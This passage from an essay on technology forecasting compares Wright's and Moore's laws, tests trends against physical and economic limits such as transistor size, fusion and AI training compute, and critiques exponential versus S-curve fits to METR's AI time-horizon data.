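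Technologies that improve faster are also noisier. Across the 53 technologies, the noise K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A cost with a slope of −0.50, about as steep as that of transistors, would typically have a K of 0.4. With twenty years of data, one standard deviation in a ten-year forecast would be a factor of eight in either direction. That range is wide, but the trend would cut the cost by a factor of about 150 over the same ten years.

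These results are the best evidence that extrapolation works, but they make it look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, and dropped the other 13. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by more than a tenth a year in their data. A forecaster working partway through those records could not have known which technologies to drop. The individual series suggested a figure nearer 25 percent, but Farmer and Lafond chose 63 percent because it matched the errors, so the match does not independently test the size of the errors. It is still impressive that one number fitted forecasts made both one and twenty years ahead.

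Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than Farmer and Lafond's method predicted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes the opposite bias in a comparison for six energy technologies, where every method, including asking experts, predicted slower cost reductions than actually occurred. It also describes a forecast of transistors per processor, based on data up to 2014, whose range included all the actual values up to 2018. Since the bias changes direction from one study to another, forecasters have little reason to shift the trend line up or down.

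### Time or production

Costs may fall because time passes or because people make more of something. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the costs of making aeroplanes, proposed that cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Wright's law is

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

where B and w are constants for each technology. Every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.4, each doubling cuts the cost by 24 percent. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. The rival formula, in which cost falls exponentially with time, is a general version of Moore's law.

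Nagy and colleagues compared these two formulas and four others on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that used only annual production did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the size of the factory. But the differences between formulas were only about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies.

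Wright's and Moore's laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially over time. Suppose that the logarithm of cumulative production rises by 0.25 a year while the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10. Cost then follows Wright's law with w = 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. Devendra Sahal pointed this out decades ago, and Nagy and colleagues found that the values of w in their data were close to those his argument predicts. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law predicted too low a cost, the other nearly always did too, and by a similar amount.

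The choice of law matters when production growth changes. Suppose the growth rate of cumulative production halves to 0.125 a year. Under Moore's law, a one-dollar product still costs 37 cents after ten years, but under Wright's law it costs 61 cents. The choice also matters for policy, because if Wright's law describes a cause, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them. The hindcasts are weak evidence of causation, because the same pattern would appear if falling prices caused the growth in sales. Technologies whose production collapsed would provide a better test, but Nagy and colleagues had very few.

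Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which adds another source of error. And a forecaster has to decide whose production or costs to count. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares a version that lets each country's costs drift away from other countries' with one that ties them to the world average. The two versions' central forecasts were about equally accurate, but the first overstated the uncertainty.

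Adding still more information has so far often made forecasts worse, although Farmer and Lafond expected that data such as research spending or patents would help. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula that combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they left it out of their final comparison. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting when the best performance in a field would advance. Adding twenty facts about the products on the market to four facts about past advances made forecasts less accurate in most of the 19 test years, and made the more confident ones overconfident. When records are short, a formula with more variables can easily fit chance patterns that won't recur.

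### Why lines stay straight

None of this explains why progress is so regular. In *Is Science Slowing Down?*, Alexander briefly suggested a model in which progress is the result of a thousand coin flips a year. Suppose an industry tries 1,000 small improvements every year, and each has an even chance of cutting costs by 0.02 percent. About 500 succeed, so costs fall by 10 percent, give or take 0.3 percentage points. If the industry instead tries ten improvements worth 2 percent each, costs still fall by 10 percent on average, but give or take about 3 percentage points. A trend made up of many small advances is therefore much steadier than one made up of a few big ones.

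Real trends are noisier than the coin-flip model predicts. The yearly noise in solar prices is nearly fifty times what a thousand coin flips would produce. Some shocks affect every manufacturer at once, as when material costs pushed up the price of solar power in the 2000s. The model may still explain why researchers' separate successes and failures average out, but something else must cause most of the variation that remains.

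A trend line can also stay straight because growing effort offsets growing difficulty. Suppose each halving of a cost takes ten times as much total effort as the previous one. If effort grows tenfold every decade, the cost halves every decade. If effort stops growing, progress slows even though nobody has hit a physical limit. Stuart Kauffman's models of search, which a commenter on Alexander's essay cites, give one reason to expect such diminishing returns. In these models, finding an improvement to something already good takes much more searching than improving something poor.

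Shared targets may help explain the straight lines in some industries. Chipmakers and their suppliers treated Moore's law as a schedule, so each company had a reason to spend more when it fell behind and less reason to hurry when it was ahead. If most industries worked this way, costs would return to the old trend line after a shock. Farmer and Lafond found that costs usually don't, so targets probably explain only a few of the straight lines.

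The best-documented explanation is growing inputs. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides growth into two factors, the number of researchers and the progress each one contributes. The eighteenfold increase in chip researchers that Alexander discussed comes from their work. Their 2017 working paper estimates that research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year for chips and 5 percent a year for crop yields. At the rate for chips, it halves about every ten years.

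For corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton, the number of researchers working on yields rose between 3-fold and 25-fold from 1960 to 2015, according to MIT Sloan. Meanwhile, yield growth stayed about the same or slowed. The range is wide partly because Bloom and colleagues measured research in two ways. Clancy explains that their narrow measure covers breeding and engineering better crops, while the broad one adds work on things like pesticides and fertilisers. Even on the broad measure, research on corn and soybeans grew 6-fold.

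These input figures are much less certain than the transistor counts. In a draft from January 2017, Bloom and colleagues put the increase in chip researchers at 75-fold instead of 18-fold. By either figure, inputs grew a great deal, but the two would give very different estimates of how quickly research is getting harder.

Some economists reject the comparison itself. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips went through about 25 doublings after the early 1970s, which made them some 32 million times as dense. It argues that no one should be surprised that the next doubling takes far more researchers than the first, since it adds vastly more transistors. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, answered a similar question at the conference Alexander attended by arguing that a discovery usually brings a percentage improvement. A material that lets engineers make transistors 5 percent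 smaller in one direction lets them fit about 5 percent more on a chip, however many it held before.

Webb's answer is reasonable for chips, but a forecaster can leave open whether exponential growth is the natural baseline and ask what would happen to the trend if the number of researchers stopped growing. Suppose the difficulty of further progress depends on the density already reached. Density grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. If the number of researchers then stayed fixed, the growth rate after t years would be 35/(1 + 0.068t) percent, falling to 21 percent after ten years and 15 percent after twenty. The slowdown would be gradual, and the earlier transistor data would not show that it was coming. Anyone extending an output trend should therefore also plot its inputs and ask how long they can keep growing.

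### Metrics chosen afterwards

Critics object that once progress has happened, someone can always find a metric that makes it look smooth. Suppose a computer program unexpectedly beats the best human players of a game. A defender of trend extrapolation then finds that the program's rating rose steadily over a few years in one company's internal records. Nobody outside the company could have used that trend to predict the win, because they had not seen the ratings.

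Defenders reply that they expect regular progress only on metrics that many people are already working hard to improve. These people find the large, easy improvements quickly, so most of the remaining ones are small. Where few people have tried, a serious effort can produce a jump. In a published discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, two other writers on AI forecasting, Paul Christiano says that rapid progress at the board game Go was possible because people had invested so little in it.

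This is a good reply if the forecaster names the metric and shows that the effort is large before the result is known. Otherwise, the forecaster can explain away any jump as the result of too little effort. Farmer and Lafond's study avoids part of the problem because it used unit cost for nearly every technology instead of choosing the smoothest-looking measure for each.

However, choosing a metric in advance doesn't guarantee that its scale means anything. The 2026 post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that this is a serious problem for measures of AI. The same series of models forms a nearly straight line on an index of test scores, but a steep exponential when measured by the length of task the models can complete. The post compares such scores to those on a school exam, where a pupil who gets six questions right out of ten has probably learned more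 than one who gets four, but isn't 50 percent better at mathematics. Equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in ability, so a straight line on such a graph doesn't show that ability is growing steadily.

This problem mostly doesn't affect prices, because when a price halves, the same money buys twice as much. A trend in test scores can still help forecast when a system will reach a particular score.

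## Checking a trend against physical and economic limits

A fitted trend gives no hint of where it must stop, but a feasibility analysis often can. The forecaster looks for the best value that known physics and plausible designs allow, and divides it by today's value to get the headroom. The time the trend would take to use up the headroom is

years left = T × log₂(headroom)

where T is the doubling time in years. A 1,000-fold headroom is almost exactly ten doublings, so a quantity that doubles every two years would use it up in about 20 years.

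If a quantity doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the estimated limit moves the date when the trend reaches it by only 2 × log₂(10), or 6.6 years. A rough limit is therefore often enough for fast exponentials but not for slow ones, because the error in the date is proportional to the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time to use up 1,000-fold headroom | Shift in the date if the limit is wrong by a factor of ten |
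|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 6.6 years |
| 20 years | 199 years | 66 years |

An error in the doubling time can matter nearly as much. If the true doubling time is 2.5 years instead of 2, the same headroom lasts 25 years.

Progress usually slows before the date when the extrapolated exponential would reach the limit. On a standard S-curve, the quantity reaches only half its ceiling by that date, and it is already 10% below the exponential about three doubling times earlier. With a two-year doubling time, the slowdown should be visible about six years before the calculated date.

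### Moore's own check

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, checked his trend in components per chip against engineering when he first published it. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) reported that each component was cheapest on a chip with about 50 of them, and that this number had been doubling roughly every year. His line went through just five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He extended it ten years and predicted 65,000 components by 1975.

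Moore then asked whether anyone could build a chip with 65,000 components. Manufacturers could already place transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Silicon wafers were then at least an inch across, and a one-inch wafer had room for about 196,000 components, 3,900 times as many as the cheapest chips carried. His forecast required ten doublings, and the wafer had room for about twelve, so the forecast did not depend on anyone making smaller transistors.

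He also considered how many chips would be faulty. He found no barrier like the thermodynamic equilibrium that limits the yield of many chemical reactions, and concluded that better yields needed only engineering effort. Heat looked manageable because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. Smaller circuits could also run faster for the same power per unit area.

Five points are a poor basis for a ten-year forecast, and these checks were a better reason to believe it. But they showed only that the chip was possible, not how soon the industry would build it. In 1975 Moore changed his forecast to a doubling every two years (Mollick, 2006), which reduces the expected gain over a decade from 1,000-fold to 32-fold.

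Such arithmetic can also test forecasts against each other, as with those of an early panel of industry leaders that Moore recalls in *Understanding Moore's Law*. One panellist, Knowles, expected 250,000 logic gates on a wafer, which Moore thought wild. Another, Hogan, expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Haggerty, whom Moore considered the most perceptive, expected the industry to produce 750 million gates a year. Together, these forecasts meant that 3,000 wafers, costing $30,000 in total, would supply the whole industry for a year, so at least one forecast had to be badly wrong. The industry achieved what Knowles predicted, but Haggerty's estimate of demand was far too low.

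### How small a transistor can get

A few years after his article, Moore asked Carver Mead of Caltech whether electron tunnelling, the leakage of electrons through very thin barriers, would limit how small transistors could get. Mead and his student Bruce Hoeneisen worked out the answer. Most chips use MOS transistors, in which a voltage on a gate controls the current through a channel of silicon. A thin oxide layer insulates the gate from the channel. As the transistor shrinks, the electric field across the oxide rises until the insulation fails. The two ends of the channel also get so close that the gate can no longer shut off the current.

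Hoeneisen and Mead (1971), in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, calculated that these two effects allowed a channel a tenth as long as any yet made. Electron beams could draw patterns precisely enough to manufacture it, and a square centimetre could hold 10 to 100 million transistors. In the interview *Q&A*, Mead gives the smallest size as 150 nanometres and recalls that this was about a hundred times smaller than anyone had thought possible. He probably exaggerates the contrast, because if 150 nanometres was a tenth of the smallest existing channel, engineers had already made transistors far below the limit he says people believed in.

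In the mid-1970s, the smallest features on IBM's memory chips measured 5,000 nanometres, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*. *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988) reports that feature sizes had shrunk by about 13 percent a year since 1958. At that rate, shrinking from 5,000 to 150 nanometres takes 25 years, so the trend could continue until about 1999 with transistors that engineers already knew how to design.

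Chipmakers then went past the limit. Dimensions were below 100 nanometres by 2006, according to the Computer History Museum. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on about eight square centimetres, about a hundred times the highest density that Hoeneisen and Mead envisaged. If density doubles every two years, a hundredfold error in the limit changes the date when the trend reaches it by about 13 years. Their analysis was still very useful in 1971, when the practical question was whether the trend had years or decades left.

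### Limits of physics and limits of a design

Other engineers later announced limits that were far too conservative. In the 1990s the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* put the shortest workable channel at about 100 nanometres. The calculation assumed a conventional transistor with evenly distributed impurities, an oxide three nanometres thick and particular voltages, all of which engineers could change. By the 32-nanometre generation they had thinned the oxide to about five molecules, according to Electronic Design's *Tiny Transistors! Giant Molecules! Moore’s Law Crashes Into The Laws of Physics*. They also switched to other insulators, and later built transistors whose gates wrap around the channel.

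A limit of physics applies to every design. SpaceRef's *A map for the future* describes one that James Meindl and Jeffrey Davis worked out, the minimum energy needed to switch a bit. It depends only on the absolute temperature and is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Meindl and Davis regarded the other limits on chips as much less absolute, because they rest on assumptions about devices and circuits. Meindl told SpaceNews that the industry had always needed "clever inventions that couldn't be predicted".

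A cautious feasibility analysis shows only that one design works, so it gives a minimum for how far the technology can improve. The laws of physics set the maximum, and the trend will probably end somewhere between the two.

The gap between a technology's current performance and its physical limit can be very wide. An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules each. If each calculation requires 5,000 bits to switch, the thermodynamic minimum is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per calculation, so efficiency could improve about 50,000-fold. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* finds that the energy efficiency of AI chips has improved by 28 percent a year, doubling every 2.8 years. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in 44 years, or about nine years sooner or later if the guess of 5,000 is wrong by a factor of ten. Thermodynamics therefore gives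 no reason to expect the trend to stop before the 2050s, although a more practical obstacle may well stop it.

### The end of faster clocks

Rapid growth in processor clock speeds ended abruptly in the mid-2000s. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking a transistor by some factor makes it faster by the same factor. If the voltage falls in step, the heat per unit area stays the same, so each generation of chips could run faster without getting hotter. Intel's desktop processors went from about 5 million clock cycles a second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. In 2024 the fastest ran at about 6 billion.

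The gains ended because designers could not keep lowering the voltage. At low voltages a transistor leaks current even when it is switched off. A National Academies volume, written when features measured about 2,000 nanometres, had already stated that if the voltage is held fixed, heat per unit area grows with the cube of the shrinkage. Halving every dimension then means removing eight times as much heat from the same area. An engineer could have predicted decades ahead that the trend would break, though the exact year would have been difficult to predict.

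Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Extrapolating the trend in clock speed would have given badly wrong forecasts after 2004, but extrapolating transistor counts would have worked well for at least another decade.

Transistor density is now improving much more slowly too. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. It advertised a density about 15 percent higher than the previous generation's, whereas the old trend would have doubled density in two years. "2-nanometre" is a marketing name that no longer describes any dimension of the transistor. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the number of calculations AI chips perform per dollar was still doubling every two years. Designers have achieved this partly by using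 less precise arithmetic and by packaging fast memory next to the processor. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Trends that broke

The top speed of crewed vehicles rose from about 1,100 kilometres an hour in 1947 to 39,900 in May 1969, when Apollo 10 returned from the Moon. That is a doubling every 4.2 years. Another fifty years at the same rate would have brought people to a seventh of the speed of light, but nobody has yet travelled much faster than the crew of Apollo 10.

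An engineer could have used the rocket equation to foresee this break in the trend. Doubling a rocket's gain in speed means squaring its mass ratio, so a hydrogen rocket that needs a ratio of 8.5 to reach orbit would need 72. The heat of the burning fuel limits the exhaust speed, so better engineering of the same kind of rocket would not have helped much. In the 1960s, American engineers tested nuclear rocket engines with an exhaust speed of about 8 kilometres a second, which would have reduced the ratio for the doubled speed to about 10. The laws of physics therefore allowed roughly one more doubling, but nobody wanted to pay for it, and the government cancelled the programme in 1973.

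Progress in fusion stopped for a similar reason. Physicists measure it by the triple product, which multiplies the density of the hot fuel, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. In tokamaks, which confine the fuel with magnets in a ring-shaped chamber, the triple product doubled roughly every two years from the late 1960s to the late 1990s. By then the best result was within a factor of a few of the level needed for a reaction that keeps itself hot, and the trend would have reached that level in less than a decade. A quarter of a century later, no tokamak had clearly beaten the 1990s record.

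Larger tokamaks hold their heat longer, so engineers knew early on that the next step would require a bigger machine. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has about ten times the plasma volume of JET, the largest of the earlier machines. It will cost tens of billions of dollars, and its managers now expect to begin operating with the intended fuel in 2039. An engineer in 1995 who compared the price of the next machine with research budgets would have had good reason to predict a long pause, even though the gap between the triple product and its required value, considered on its own, suggested that success was near.

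The cost of sequencing a human genome broke its trend twice. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the cost fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $7 million in late 2007, halving every 20 months. In the next four years it fell to under $8,000, halving every five months. From 2011 to 2022 it halved only every 2.7 years, reaching about $500.

The steep fall in DNA sequencing costs came from machines that read millions of fragments at once instead of a few dozen. Early versions were on sale before 2007, and anyone who examined them could have expected a large drop that the cost trend did not show. The later slowdown was harder to predict. Sequencing was nowhere near a physical limit, so a calculation of the remaining headroom in 2011 would have suggested many more years of rapid progress. The usual explanations are that the switch to parallel reading could happen only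 once and that Illumina came to dominate the market. An engineer might have anticipated the first, but the second is a question of economics.

None of these trends reached a final physical limit, so a forecaster who checks only the physics will tend to overestimate how long a trend will last. The forecaster should also estimate what the next step would cost and who would pay for it.

### Whether AI training can keep growing

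Developers train AI models with more and more computation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone use (twofold) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold) grew at their peaks. The largest run by then had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and Epoch AI examined whether the necessary inputs would exist.

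For each constraint, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and converted it into the largest run it would allow.

| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
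| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | runs of at most about nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But the researchers expected chips to be four times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 6 gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors. The researchers then projected that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI in 2030 and that one company could devote a quarter of it, about 8 gigawatts, to a single run.

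For chips, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. The study projected that production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Its median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents available for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Data are measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web has about 500 trillion. Developers get the best results by increasing model size and data in proportion, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the computation. Text alone would run out in about five years, but images and video would add to the supply. The study left out text written by AI models, which might remove the constraint but would require a lot of computation.

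The latency limit exists because a model must process its training data in batches, one after another, and the signals within each batch take time to travel between chips. Larger models have more layers for the signals to pass through. If a run can last only nine months, these delays limit how much data the model can process.

The study concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power the first constraint and chips the second. These ranges are wide, but growth is so fast that they correspond to short periods. The estimates for data span a factor of more than 3,000, which is less than six years of fourfold annual growth. Growth would reach the latency limit, which seems remote in the table, only two to five years after 2030.

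The study did not predict whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* again found that growth could continue. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

### Which constraint binds now

The trend has continued so far. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That leaves room for a 400-fold increase before the limit of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or about four years of growth at the current rate.

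Limits on power have not stopped companies from building large data centres. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest one rose from 80,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents between August 2024 and May 2026, doubling every seven months. The planned sites in its data imply slower growth, from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, doubling about every ten months. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because companies may not have announced all their sites. The 2024 study estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Even if capacity doubled only every ten months, one site could have that many by early 2030.

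Such a site would need a lot of electricity. In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. According to an estimate in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), all the AI chips in the world drew a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. New gas and solar plants take under two years to build, while new transmission lines in the United States take about ten. Power could easily become the tightest constraint later in the decade. Epoch AI still expected this in April 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

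Chips are probably a tighter constraint than power now. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* listed an analysis showing that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If a lack of power were the main obstacle, chips would pile up uninstalled and chipmakers would have little reason to pay so much for memory. This evidence is indirect, because memory also costs more when designers put more of it on each chip. Chip supply can also grow suddenly, as when the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

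Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for only a limited time. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. If their use grows fourfold a year while the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold, their share would rise by a factor of 1.6 each year, from 25 percent to 100 percent in three years. Longer runs and less precise arithmetic could postpone a slowdown somewhat, but continuing the trend into the 2030s would require chip production to speed up.

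Money may limit the trend before then. Anthropic's spending on computation reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in that same quarter. After that, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep spending growing faster than income. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records cost about $35 billion, and a cluster for the 2030 run would cost several times as much, so the trend now depends on whether investors will finance the extra spending.

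## Telling an exponential from an S-curve in AI data

Companies will keep paying for larger training runs only if the resulting models can do more. The best-known record of what models can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Researchers disagree about whether its data show an exponential or the early part of an S-curve.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate takes four steps:

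1. Skilled people attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate if nobody has finished it.
2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which it crosses 50 percent.
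4. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line.

The curve in the third step is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has a 67 percent chance on a one-hour task and 33 percent on a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes.

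METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task, or that it can work unattended for two hours.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The last column of the table starts from the new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes in November 2025, and extrapolates to September 2026.

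| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Implied horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 14 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 49 hours |

The estimated doubling time depends more on the choice of window than on the choice of tasks, but changing about a third of the tasks still shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 by a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, including a 55 percent increase for GPT-5.

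In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake. Its fitting procedure had penalized large values of β, which made the success curves too shallow and the horizons of the strongest models too long. According to METR, removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier ones less. With a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 percent cut means the trend reaches any given horizon about a month later.

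### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that the data support a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, and its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They wrote that they were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own.

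They didn't report a ceiling, but it can be estimated roughly from METR's figures. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the old tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A curve passing between them would be at a little over 100 minutes at the inflection point in early June, so its ceiling would be about three and a half hours.

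METR had already measured a model above that ceiling. In December 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, but Ge and colleagues did not include this model. That result alone was weak evidence against their curve, because METR's confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on its new tasks. Those tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent, but raising the ceiling by as much would still leave it under five and a half hours, so this particular S-curve was almost certainly wrong.

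The S-curve had seemed to fit much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. An error of 20 percent is 35 minutes for a model with a horizon of nearly three hours but only one minute for GPT-4, so the recent models largely determined the S-curve's fit. A curve with the ceiling and inflection point above, drawn through the 2025 models, gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute in March 2023. METR had measured 5.4 minutes, so the curve is off by a factor of more than ten, but by only about five minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the different fitting methods made the comparison unfair.

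Their other argument concerned the cause of the growth. They suggested that developers had first improved base models by adding data and parameters, and that those gains then levelled off. From late 2024, developers trained models to reason step by step before answering, which started a new period of rapid improvement. Ge and colleagues modelled this as

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

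where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve and the γs are constants. They proved that a product of several staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. In their fit, base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026.

This argument, which resembles Stine's account of successive vehicles, has held up better than the simple S-curve. Extending the exponential assumes that developers will keep finding new sources of improvement. Ge and colleagues were right that past breakthroughs do not guarantee more, but their model can't predict when the breakthroughs will stop, because it includes only the two kinds of progress they already knew about.

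### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

Let E be the value an exponential would reach on some date, and K the ceiling of an S-curve that began growing at the same rate from far below its ceiling. The S-curve's value on that date is approximately

E / (1 + E/K)

Suppose E is one hour. The S-curve is 9 percent below the exponential if the ceiling is 10 hours, and 0.1 percent below if the ceiling is 1,000 hours. A forecaster would have to measure horizons to within a few percent to tell these ceilings apart, but METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

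Measuring more models reduces the random error less than one might hope, because they all attempt largely the same tasks. If the long tasks happen to suit AI models, every recent estimate will be too high. The evidence that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025 came from only three later models, and each model's confidence interval included values both below and far above the fitted curve.

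METR gives the same reason for not fitting an S-curve: small differences in data from the left side of the curve can lead to "wildly different asymptotes". It also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. This is a good reason to distrust any ceiling fitted to the data, but there may still be one.

A Bayesian reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compared four curves, all of which fitted METR's newer data about equally well. Its statistical model, borrowed from educational testing, gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks that take people an hour need not be equally hard for an AI model. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50 percent horizon of one month and of 125 years, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated programming.

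| Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The three curves that keep growing reach one-month tasks within a year of each other. They reach 125-year tasks within two and a half years of each other, while the remaining curve, which levels off, rarely reaches tasks that long.

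Someone from METR replied that with older models included, going back to 2019, an exponential or something slightly faster would probably fit best. When the reanalysis added those models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although the older data introduced a kink that no single smooth curve captured.

The replies also disputed the 80 percent horizon. For the most recent model in question, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 5 minutes, while METR gave 42. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, whose estimates for recent systems were about twice METR's. Such disagreements matter a great deal for deciding what to trust a model with today, but much less for long-range forecasts, because raising or lowering the whole line by a factor of ten changes the dates by only about a year.

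### Curves that reach infinity

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, relied partly on a faster-than-exponential curve in which each doubling of the horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that just over four. Infinitely many doublings would take 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon on a fixed date, as Stine's curve did for speed.

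That date does not depend on the starting horizon. With these settings, a model that can do one-second tasks and a model that can do day-long tasks both reach an infinite horizon in 50 months. This is a serious objection, because the forecast then depends largely on the assumed rate of acceleration and hardly at all on the measured horizon. METR's data do not supply that rate. The Bayesian reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and the data did not move the estimate of that date from where the analyst's initial assumptions had put it.

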